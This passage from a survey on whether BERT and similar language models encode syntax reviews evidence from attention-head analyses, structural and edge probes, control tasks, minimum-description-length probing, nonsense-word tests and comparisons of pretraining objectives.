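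Hoover and colleagues trained a BERT model from scratch and extracted trees at intervals. The trees' attachment score was highest after 100,000 steps, while the model's predictions went on improving until about a million. During that later training, the estimated dependences presumably moved closer to the true ones, as the bound implies, but the trees came no closer to the reference. So the direct statistical dependences in English only partly overlap with the links in a dependency tree, and a model that estimates the dependences better does not necessarily recover the links better.

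A low score on this test doesn't show that a model lacks syntax, either. Hoover and colleagues compared two recurrent networks of the same design, one of which had also been trained to reconstruct hand-annotated trees. The trees extracted from that network's predictions scored 45, against 44 for the other. Since training in syntax raised the score by only one point, the method is a poor detector of what a network has learned about syntax. Evidence for that has to come from the network's attention weights and internal vectors.

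## Does attention follow grammatical relations?

If an attention head usually assigns its largest weights to pairs of words linked in a dependency tree, that is evidence for the first premise, that the model encodes syntactic structure. Anyone with the model can check for this pattern without training a probe.

### From weights to links

The table shows invented attention weights for one head on the sentence *The chef chopped the onion*. Each row gives the weights that the word on the left puts on the five words in the sentence.

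| | The | chef | chopped | the | onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **chef** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **chopped** | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| **the** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| **onion** | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The simplest method picks, for each word, the other word with the largest weight in its row. It correctly links *The* to *chef*, *chef* to *chopped* and *the* to *onion*, but it links *onion* to *the* instead of *chopped*. The verb is the root, so the method recovers three links out of four, a UAS of 75. The links also don't make a tree, because none of them joins *the onion* to the rest of the sentence.

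Researchers build a tree from the weights by finding the maximum spanning tree, the one with the largest total weight, as Zhang and Hashimoto did with their estimates of dependence. Each pair of words has two weights, one in each direction, and researchers usually multiply them, as *More Room for Language* (2024) does. For *chopped* and *onion* the product is 0.45 × 0.30, or 0.135. The other high products are 0.22 for *the* and *onion*, 0.15 for *chef* and *chopped*, and 0.12 for *The* and *chef*. These four links join all five words and match the reference tree, so the UUAS is 100, compared with 75 for linking each word to the next.

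### The best head for each relation

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, applied the largest-weight method to all 144 heads of the smaller BERT, using *Wall Street Journal* sentences with reference trees in Stanford Dependencies. For the words split into several tokens, about 8% of the total, they added up the weights going to the tokens and averaged the weights coming from them. They ignored the special symbols that BERT adds to its input. For each type of link, they reported the best head and compared it with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left, using whichever distance worked best for that type.

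| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | *the* – *onion* | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object and verb | *onion* – *chopped* | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | *was* – *chopped* | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessor and noun | *her* – *knife* | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its noun | *to* – *cabinet* | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective and noun | *sharp* – *knife* | 75.6 | 68.3 |
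| Noun and a noun that modifies it | *kitchen* – *knife* | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | *chef* – *chopped* | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Verb and the clause that completes it | *think* – *left* in *I think they left* | 48.8 | 12.4 |
| All links | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

For objects, the head more than doubles the score of the fixed-distance rule, which is striking because BERT was trained without labelled syntax. For subjects, the relation that determines the choice between *is* and *are* in the keys sentence, the best head beats the rule by only 13 points and misses about two links in five. For nouns that modify nouns, the gain is almost zero.

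Some heads also link words differently from the human annotators. In *the chef's knife*, one head links *'s* to *knife*, while the reference tree links *chef* to *knife*. Clark and colleagues counted the head's link as correct, and the 80.5% score for possessors depends on that decision.

Clark and colleagues concluded that individual attention heads don't capture dependency structure as a whole. The best head scored 34.5 over all links, against 26.3 for a rule that attaches every word to the next one.

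Heads also specialise in relations that depend heavily on meaning. One head picked out an earlier mention of the same person or thing for 65% of expressions, compared with 52% for a rule that looks for a matching word.

Later work has found the same kind of specialisation elsewhere. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) treats syntactic heads as well established in both language models and translation systems. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) calls this specialisation Syntactic Attention Structure and describes experiments that suppressed it during training.

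### The search for a head that parses whole sentences

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on larger models, including a BERT with 24 layers of 16 heads. They used the 1,000 English sentences in the Parallel Universal Dependencies collection. The largest-weight method gave results similar to those of Clark and colleagues. The best head recovered 86.4% of objects and 60.7% of subjects, while guessing the word at a fixed distance recovered about 40% of each. For adjectives, the best head recovered 84.0% and the fixed-distance guess 78.7%.

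They then built spanning trees to look for a "generalist" head, one whose weights give the whole parse. They found none that did substantially better than a baseline that links each word to the next, even though their tree method, unlike the baseline, was given the correct root of each sentence.

Fine-tuning changed little. The best score for objects was 84.2% after training on CoLA, the grammar task, and 83.0% after MNLI. MNLI did improve the scores for some long-distance links. The score for adverbial clauses, such as *when he left*, rose from 26.6% to 34.5%, and the score for clauses that serve as subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. The second rise probably represents only four clauses, because all the percentages reported for clausal subjects are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the collection contains only 27 of them. The relations are therefore still there when the fine-tuned model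 does its task, but the weights would also stay the same if the task had no use for them.

A tree can also describe how words group into phrases. Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, tested whether heads reflect this grouping, which linguists call constituency. The method assumes that neighbouring words in the same phrase distribute their attention similarly. It measures how much each word's attention weights differ from the next word's, splits the sentence where the difference is largest, and repeats this within each part. In the chef sentence, the first split should fall between *chef* and *chopped*.

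On *Wall Street Journal* test sentences, the best BERT head had an F1 score of 39.47, and a baseline tree that splits off the first word each time scored 39.46. The method explains part of this match. English phrases tend to branch to the right, so Luo, following earlier work, added a bonus to differences near the start of the sentence, which pushes every tree towards the shape of the baseline. The results by phrase type are more informative. The best heads recovered 46.5% of noun phrases, against 24.9% for the baseline, and 65.0% of adverb phrases, against 38.1%, but did slightly worse than the baseline on verb phrases.

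After fine-tuning on four GLUE tasks, the best head's score moved by less than a point in seven of eight cases. The exception was RoBERTa on QNLI, where the score rose from 39.60 to 43.95.

Luo also ranked the heads in each layer by their tree scores and switched some of them off. BERT answered more than 80% of QQP questions correctly with the seven lowest-ranked heads in every layer off, over ten points more than with the seven highest-ranked off. RoBERTa showed the opposite pattern on QQP when six or fewer heads per layer were off. The BERT result may mean that the task needs syntax, or only that heads with clear phrase boundaries carry more information of every kind, but the RoBERTa result weakens both explanations.

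### Other languages and training on trees

English has a fairly rigid word order, so a head that looks a certain distance to the left may appear to follow grammar. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, therefore tested a multilingual version of BERT in 18 languages. They built spanning trees for each of its 144 heads, using the same parallel collection as Htut and colleagues. The best head beat linking neighbours in every language, by 47 to 36 in English and 53 to 40 in Czech, but by only one point in French, Italian and Chinese. (The neighbour score for English is lower here than the 54 on short newspaper sentences partly because Universal Dependencies links content words directly, across the small words between them.)

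Attention heads for particular relations carried over between languages better than whole trees did. English subjects often stand just before the verb, so picking the word at a fixed distance from the verb finds 39% of them. In Hindi, where the object usually comes between subject and verb, this method finds only 10%. The same head recovered 60% of subjects in English and 52% in Hindi, which a head that only tracked position could not do.

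Next, Ravishankar and colleagues trained the model to parse, using hand-annotated trees. The best English head's score rose from 47 to 71 and the best Spanish head's from 50 to 77, so attention weights can encode most of a tree after this training. Some of the increase may come from memorisation, because they fine-tuned the model on the same collection they then tested it on. The French score rose by only four points, and the Japanese and Chinese scores fell.

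They also trained parsers on top of the model with different parts of it frozen, and scored them on separate sentences. The parsers found about the same share of links whichever parts were frozen, even when all of multilingual BERT was. The unmodified model therefore contains a good deal of syntactic information that a parser can learn to extract but that doesn't show up in the attention weights of its best head. A poor tree score from attention is weak evidence that a model lacks syntactic knowledge.

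### Choosing the best of many heads

All these studies search through many heads and report the best one, which makes the reported scores somewhat too high. Suppose that all 144 heads had a true score of 45% on some relation and their measured scores differed only by chance. On 1,000 examples, each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the best of 144 independent scores would be about four points above the true value. An advantage of one point in French, or five points for adjectives, could easily arise this way.

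The search alone could not produce the 47-point advantage for objects. When Htut and colleagues ran the search on a BERT with random weights, the best of its 384 heads recovered only 12.9% of objects and 16.8% of subjects. Random heads are a crude control, because trained heads differ from one another more systematically, but they show that the search achieves little by itself.

Adjacency is harder to rule out as an explanation, because related words often stand next to each other. Clark and colleagues found nine heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous or next word. Such a head will pick out many articles and adjectives without distinguishing them from other neighbours.

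Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, measured the overlap. For each head, they divided the average weight on grammatically related words by the average weight on all tokens. In an input of 20 tokens the average weight is 0.05, so a head that gives related words an average of 0.20 has a ratio of 4. They called a head syntactic if its mean ratio over 1,000 inputs was significantly above 3, and local if the same held for words within two positions. Without the significance test, a few unusual inputs could give a head a role it didn't generally have.

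In BERT models fine-tuned on four GLUE tasks, about 71% of the syntactic heads were also local, with the share ranging from 42% to 89% by task. Because words are so often grammatically related to their neighbours, it is unclear whether a given head is better described as syntactic or local. The overlap suggests that a count of "syntactic heads" overstates how many follow syntax itself. The best evidence that heads follow syntax comes from relations that are hard to predict from position, such as objects in English and subjects in Hindi.

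### Weights and the information that flows

A large weight doesn't always mean that a word contributes much. A head's output for word $i$ is

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on word $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is that word's vector after the head has transformed it. A word with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.3. A word with a weight of only 0.2 but a vector of length 3 adds twice as much.

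Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that the lengths of the transformed vectors matter most for the special symbols. More than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the symbol that separates passages. Clark and colleagues had suggested that heads attend to it when their usual relation is absent, and had found that changing those weights barely affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained why by showing that the separator's transformed vectors are short when its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancel. Among ordinary words the correlation is only −0.06, and the lengths typically vary by about 22% around their mean, too little to change the order when one word has several times the weight of another. The studies above leave out the special symbols, so they avoid the worst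 of the problem.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) raised a broader objection in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained networks with a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention explains an answer, the words with large weights should be the ones whose removal changes it, and different weights should lead to different answers.

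Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. For one negative film review, the network put a large weight on *waste*, but they found other weights, with the emphasis on *was*, that gave the same prediction. Across their tasks, shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. The exceptions were cases like diagnosing diabetes from medical records, where a few telling words determine the prediction.

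In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but disputed the rest of Jain and Wallace's argument. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so no trained network had produced those weights, and that one answer can have several valid explanations. When they replaced the learned weights with equal ones, the scores hardly moved on two news datasets, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them. They argued that tasks that don't need attention can't be used to test whether it explains anything.

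They then trained networks to give nearly the same answers as the originals but with different attention weights, and gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes data, the classifier scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal ones. The alternatives were much less useful in three of four datasets, so the original weights carry information about which words matter.

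The dispute is unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends methods designed to measure the importance of input words in place of attention. But the dispute is mostly about why a model gave one particular answer. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, separate this from explaining how a model behaves in general, and regard syntax as one of the more favourable cases for attention. Clark and colleagues reply similarly to Jain and Wallace. They want to know what BERT has learned, and a head that follows grammatical objects is evidence of that even if a later task doesn't use it.

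The objection is stronger against the third premise, that the fine-tuned model uses the structure. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights with that head's average over many texts, so the weights were the same for every sentence and couldn't follow its grammar. They kept the models frozen and trained only a classifier on top. Performance fell by 8% on average across six tasks. In RoBERTa-base, MNLI accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.69, while the score on CoLA, the grammar test, fell from 0.47 to 0.31, on a scale where chance is 0. Attention that varies with the sentence seems to matter most when the task is grammar, but the model keeps much of its MNLI performance without it.

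Making the attention weights equal in one layer is a smaller change, and its effects are less clear. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (2019) reports tests of BERT with this change in one of its first six layers. On subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in the keys sentence, unaltered BERT scored 0.85 and the altered versions scored between 0.80 and 0.93. No single layer of those six is essential for agreement, but most of the best heads that Clark and colleagues found are in layers 7 to 9, which the tests did not alter.

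### Heads in combination

A tree may be spread over many heads, each with part of it. Clark and colleagues tested this with a probe that combines all 144 heads and estimates the probability that word $i$ is the one to which word $j$ attaches:

$$p(i\mid j)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{k}w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$, and the probe learns $w_k$ and $u_k$ from annotated trees while BERT stays fixed. The probe scored 61 UAS, well above the best single head. In a second version, the weight on each head also depended on the two words, represented by fixed vectors from an older method, GloVe. For *the* and *onion*, the probe could then rely on the head that tracks articles. This version scored 77 UAS.

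A small network that received only the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, without attention, scored 58, which makes the 61 less impressive. Comparing 58 with 77 is fairer because both methods use word vectors. When Clark and colleagues gave the second probe attention from a BERT with mostly random weights, it scored 30. The 77 therefore depends on what BERT learned in pretraining, not only on grammar the probe learned from its labels.

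Attention is also only part of each layer. After attention, a feed-forward block processes each word's vector separately. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) measures the effect of switching off individual components of language models, and attributes 65% of the effect on syntactic transformations to feed-forward blocks and 35% to attention. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey, cites evidence that attention weights are weak indicators of subject-verb agreement, which BERT handles well.

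On the first premise, the attention evidence establishes that BERT encodes some grammatical relations, especially between verbs and their objects, well beyond what position or picking the best head can explain. The evidence that it encodes a complete syntactic tree is weaker and comes from the trained probe rather than from any single head. Meaning also helps identify objects, so attention weights on ordinary sentences can't show whether a head that tracks objects relies on grammar alone.

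## What probes recover from the model's internal representations

Attention weights show which words a head draws on, but later layers can use only the information in the resulting vectors, one for each word. To test whether these vectors encode syntax, researchers freeze the model, collect its vectors for sentences with annotated trees, and train a probe to predict part of the annotation. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, they conclude that the vectors encode the syntax. Most of the disagreement about probing concerns this conclusion, because a probe trained on 40,000 annotated sentences could have learned the grammar from those sentences instead.

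### A tree as a set of distances

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) proposes using distance to define what it means for word vectors to contain a syntax tree. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the words *keys* and *are* are one link apart. *Cabinet* is next to *are* in the sentence but three links away in the tree, by way of *to* and *keys*. The distances determine the whole tree, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

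The structural probe looks for a way to measure the distance between word vectors that matches these counts. Since the vectors carry a lot besides syntax, the probe first multiplies them by a matrix $B$, which can keep some directions and discard others. The squared distance between the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ is then

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$, and nothing else, to bring these squared distances close to the distances $d_T$ in the annotated trees:

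$$\min_B\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|d_T(w^\ell_i,w^\ell_j)-d_B(h^\ell_i,h^\ell_j)^2\Big|$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the training sentences and $|s_\ell|$ is the number of words in sentence $\ell$. Dividing by $|s_\ell|^2$, the number of word pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. If every link in the parse tree has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. For example, the path from *are* to *cabinet* goes through *keys* and *to*, so by Pythagoras the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Plain distances can't always match the tree. *The*, *are* and *to* are each one link from *keys* and two links from one another, so each pair would have to lie on opposite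 sides of *keys*, which is impossible for three points.

For a new sentence, the probe computes the distance between every pair of words and takes the spanning tree with the smallest total distance as the predicted parse. A second probe of the same kind predicts each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector, which should be zero for the root.

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on *Wall Street Journal* sentences, using Stanford Dependencies and ignoring punctuation.

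| Source of the tree | UUAS | Root identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linking neighbours | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those vectors, with nearer words counting more | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

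The score of 26.8 shows that this probe can't learn to parse from the identity of the words alone. Adding an untrained recurrent layer, which mixes in information about nearby words and word order, raises the score to 59.8. Against that fairer baseline, training adds about 20 points for the smaller BERT, or roughly 19 correct links instead of 14 in a sentence with 24 links. An untrained BERT would have been a closer comparison than an untrained layer on top of ELMo's vectors, but a margin this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

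The information also takes up few of the model's dimensions. When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that $B$ could keep, the score stopped improving at 64 or 128, out of 768 in the smaller BERT and 1,024 in the larger. All three models needed about the same number.

In an accompanying blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt tested subject-verb agreement by giving the larger BERT four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe's distance between subject and verb stayed small, though the trees contained errors that no ordinary parser would make, such as attaching *the* to a verb. Giving the verb the wrong number changed little, so the probe doesn't seem to be just pairing singular verbs with singular nouns. These four sentences are only an illustration, and Hewitt left the proper study to later work.

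The score also depends on how the probe is trained. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a conventional parser that has the same small set of parameters. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe's predicted distances correlated better with the true distances. An equally simple method can therefore recover some of the links that the structural probe misses. Hewitt and Manning had accepted that a more complex probe would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test the narrow claim that one fixed transformation makes distances between vectors match distances in trees for all sentences.

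### Edge probing and what context adds

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) addresses a complementary question with edge probing, in which the probe is given words that belong together and predicts the type of relation between them. In *Atmosphere is always fun*, with *Atmosphere* and *fun* marked, the right answer is that the first is the subject of the second. The probe receives only the vectors of the marked words, so any information it needs about the rest of the sentence must already be in them.

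Tenney and colleagues also trained the same probe on the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. The difference between the two scores measures how much the surrounding words contribute. The table gives F1 scores for the smaller BERT and the gains calculated from them.

| Task | Fixed vectors | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.4 | 96.7 | 8.3 |
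| Type of phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 | 18.3 |
| Type of dependency link | 80.1 | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| Core roles (who did it, and to whom) | 74.9 | 93.6 | 18.7 |
| Other roles, such as purpose or cause | 76.4 | 85.9 | 9.5 |
| Type of name (person, organisation and so on) | 90.9 | 96.2 | 5.3 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 74.9 | 90.2 | 15.3 |
| Properties of participants, such as awareness | 81.7 | 83.8 | 2.1 |
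| Pronouns in Winograd sentences | 54.3 | 54.9 | 0.6 |
| Relation between two things, such as cause and effect | 57.4 | 82.0 | 24.6 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mostly with syntactic tasks and much less with semantic ones. The clearest evidence comes from core and non-core semantic roles. Fixed vectors do about equally well on both, but context adds twice as much for core roles, which depend closely on what is subject and what is object. On Winograd pronouns, the smaller BERT was near chance and the larger BERT reached 61.4, with a margin of error of about six points.

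The pattern has two large exceptions. The biggest gain is on classifying relations like cause and effect, a task that its designers meant to require semantic reasoning. Many of these relations are easy to guess from a word such as *caused*. When Tenney and colleagues let the fixed-vector probe for ELMo also see which words occurred anywhere in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of the full model's gain, so most of that gain came from co-occurrence. The other exception is reference, where BERT gains 15.3 points and ELMo only 8.7. The contrast between syntax and meaning is clearer in ELMo than in BERT.

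Much of the syntactic information is also local. A probe that saw only ELMo's fixed vectors for the marked words and two words on either side matched the full model on phrase types, and captured 80 to 90% of its performance on parts of speech, dependency links and core roles. The full model handled distance better. Its score on dependency links fell by only seven points between adjacent words and words eight tokens apart, while the narrow-window probes got worse quickly.

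The gains from context can't be used to divide the pretraining gain between syntax and meaning. BERT's fixed vectors also come from pretraining and already contain a lot about what words mean, so a small gain from context on a semantic task may only show that the fixed vectors held most of the information the task needs. A model that starts from random weights has neither the pretrained vectors nor the pretrained layers that add context.

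### Did the probe learn the syntax itself?

One objection to these findings is that the probe, which is trained on annotated syntax, may learn the syntax itself rather than recover it from the model. A powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task, as long as its input still identifies the words of the sentence. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier proof that, under a weak assumption, the vectors of any contextual model contain as much information about syntax as the original sentence does. Models can therefore differ in how easy the information is to extract, but not in whether it is present.

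Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control version of part-of-speech tagging gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. *Chef* might always count as a past-tense verb and *onion* as a preposition. No grammatical regularity helps, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the words. For dependency links, the control task randomly picks whether a word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo's first layer.

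| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A linear probe multiplies a vector by a single matrix, and a bilinear probe does the same for a pair of vectors. Adding a hidden layer lets a probe learn more complicated rules. Doing so raised part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points and accuracy on arbitrary tags by more than 21 points. The hidden-layer probe also learned meaningless dependency links slightly better than real ones, so its 92.3% accuracy on real links is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

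Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to limit a probe's complexity, but it lowered selectivity slightly. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective.

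A control task shows how much a probe could memorise. If selectivity is low, we can't tell from the probe's score on the real task whether it memorised the answers or recovered them from the model's representations. The evidence from the structural probe is stronger than from most, because Hewitt and Manning showed that it fails on vectors without context.

#### Counting the effort

Accuracy ignores how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed to measure the effort in bits. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's vectors for some text, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. With $K=45$ tags and no knowledge of the vectors, each tag costs $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits. Alice sends a small first block of $t_1$ tags this way. Both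 of them then train the same probe on what she has sent and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on, through $S$ stages:

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

In the formula, $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the tags, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe after stage $i$. A tag takes 0.04 bits to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 0.97, and one bit if the probe gives it 0.5. If the tags follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe finds it early and the remaining tags take few bits, whereas a probe that has to memorise the tags continues to need many bits.

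Voita and Titov applied this to the real and control tags, using a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. On ELMo's first layer, the probe was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% on the control tags, but the messages were 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 for the control tags. A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. On vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on the control tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the real tags took fewer kilobits (173 against 302). Code lengths changed little across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy depended on the design. The comparison with control tags covers only parts of speech, which are much simpler than syntax trees.

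Pimentel and colleagues prefer to show the trade-off directly. They train many probes of different complexity on the same vectors and keep those that no other probe beats on both counts. A probe with 90% accuracy and a complexity of 10 rules out one with 88% and 20, but not one with 95% and 50. The surviving probes form a curve, and researchers can compare the curves of different models. For linear probes, the method adds a penalty to the training loss:

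$$-\sum_{i}\log p(t_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_*$$

The first term falls as the probe gives the correct label $t_i$ a higher probability. The second term measures the size of the probe's matrix $W$ by the sum of its singular values. A larger $\lambda$ forces a simpler probe. Pimentel and colleagues also tried measuring a probe's complexity by how well it can memorise shuffled labels.

With the simplest probes, vectors that only identified the word, and even random vectors, almost always did better than BERT's at tagging parts of speech and labelling given dependency links. BERT still encodes parts of speech, but the best clue to a word's part of speech is usually the word itself, and BERT's vectors mix the word's identity with other information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that such tasks are too easy to show what a contextual model adds, a criticism that also applies to the dependency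 task in edge probing. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must build the whole tree, BERT and similar models did far better than vectors without context. Together with the structural probe's margin over an untrained layer, this makes it hard to attribute the trees entirely to the probes.

### Nonsense words

Probes may still be relying on word meaning. In *The chef chopped the onion*, a probe that has learned that chefs do things and onions have things done to them can link the words correctly even if the model's vectors encode no syntax.

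In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether syntactic probes also rely on meaning. They took English sentences with annotated trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical type, with grammatical endings. One altered sentence begins *I povicated your briticists very much*. The tree stays the same, and the small words, endings and word order still reveal it. Using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, they trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both the original and altered sentences. If the probes relied only on syntax, their scores should have stayed the same.

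Scores fell for every model, by an average of 15.4 UUAS points with the conventional parser as the probe. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with position information.

The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it on the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for a baseline that links neighbouring words.

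So a good part of what syntactic probes find in ordinary sentences comes from meaning. It is less clear how much of the probes' drop in performance on nonsense sentences is due to the models, because the probes had not been trained on nonsense. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that a fair test of BERT would require training the probes on such sentences too, but they had too few invented words to do so. Part of the drop may also come from the models' unfamiliarity with the invented words, a difficulty that Papadimitriou and colleagues raised about grammatical nonsense.

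The strength of the baselines is a separate problem. A five-word sentence has only $5^3=125$ possible trees if the links have no direction or label, and some are far more common than others. With directions and 36 types of link, there are just over a billion. A probe that only has to recover undirected, unlabeled trees can therefore score well by learning which shapes are common.

### Pretraining on tasks that have little to do with language

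If masked prediction teaches syntax because filling blanks requires it, a less sensible training task should leave less syntax behind. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about ...*, pretrained models of BERT's design on 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia with five different tasks:

- Masked word: the usual task, predicting the hidden word.
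- Altered word: finding which words someone has moved or replaced.
- First character: predicting only the first character of the hidden word.
- Character sum: adding up the numerical codes of the hidden word's characters and predicting the remainder after division by five.
- Random: predicting a number from 0 to 4 that has no connection with the word.

They then fine-tuned the models on GLUE and trained probes on them. The probe tasks below are to predict the depth of a sentence's syntax tree, identify its top-level phrases, detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, predict whether the subject is singular or plural, and detect a noun or verb that doesn't belong.

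| Pretraining task | GLUE average | Tree depth | Top phrases | Swapped words | Subject number | Odd word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked word | 79.8 | 41.5 | 76.9 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 61.7 |
| Altered word | 79.8 | 45.2 | 83.6 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 59.6 |
| First character | 76.7 | 43.4 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 56.5 |
| Character sum | 75.2 | 43.3 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 89.1 | 54.0 |
| Random | 56.4 | 39.6 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 50.4 |

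Apart from the random task, the differences on the syntactic probes are small, and masked word prediction doesn't come first on any of them. The altered-word model's lead on swapped words is unsurprising, since it was trained on nearly that task. Alajrami and Aletras concluded that the data and the size of the model matter more than the objective. They also concluded that models mainly learn word co-occurrence, which Sinha and colleagues had already argued from models pretrained on shuffled text.

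The strange tasks are closer to language than they look, however. The character codes of *are* sum to 312, which leaves a remainder of 2, while those of *is* sum to 220, which leaves 0. To predict the right remainder for the hidden verb in the keys sentence, a model still has to work out that the verb's subject is *keys*. The two verbs also differ in their first character. A model can reduce its loss on either task by predicting the word first, so similar probing scores may mean that several tasks teach the same syntax.

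The model pretrained on the random task is the real control. It did much worse on swapped words and subject number, although it beat the 50.1 and 67.4 that earlier work reported for an untrained BERT. On QNLI and MNLI it scored 63.3 and 67.5, close to the 62 and 66 that Sinha and colleagues found for a model without pretraining. The picture is less clear for smaller models. An eight-layer version scored 81.4 on QNLI after the random task, against 85.6 after masked word prediction. Alajrami and Aletras did not fine-tune unpretrained versions of their models, so it is hard to tell how much of the 81.4 comes from pretraining.

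The comparison between masked words and character sums is the most relevant to the syntactic explanation. The two models score about the same on the syntactic probes, but the masked word model scores 4.6 points higher on GLUE. Its lead is largest on CoLA, the grammar task, where it scores 52.8 and the character sum model scores 42.0. These probes did not detect what caused that gap.

### Recent evidence on larger and newer models

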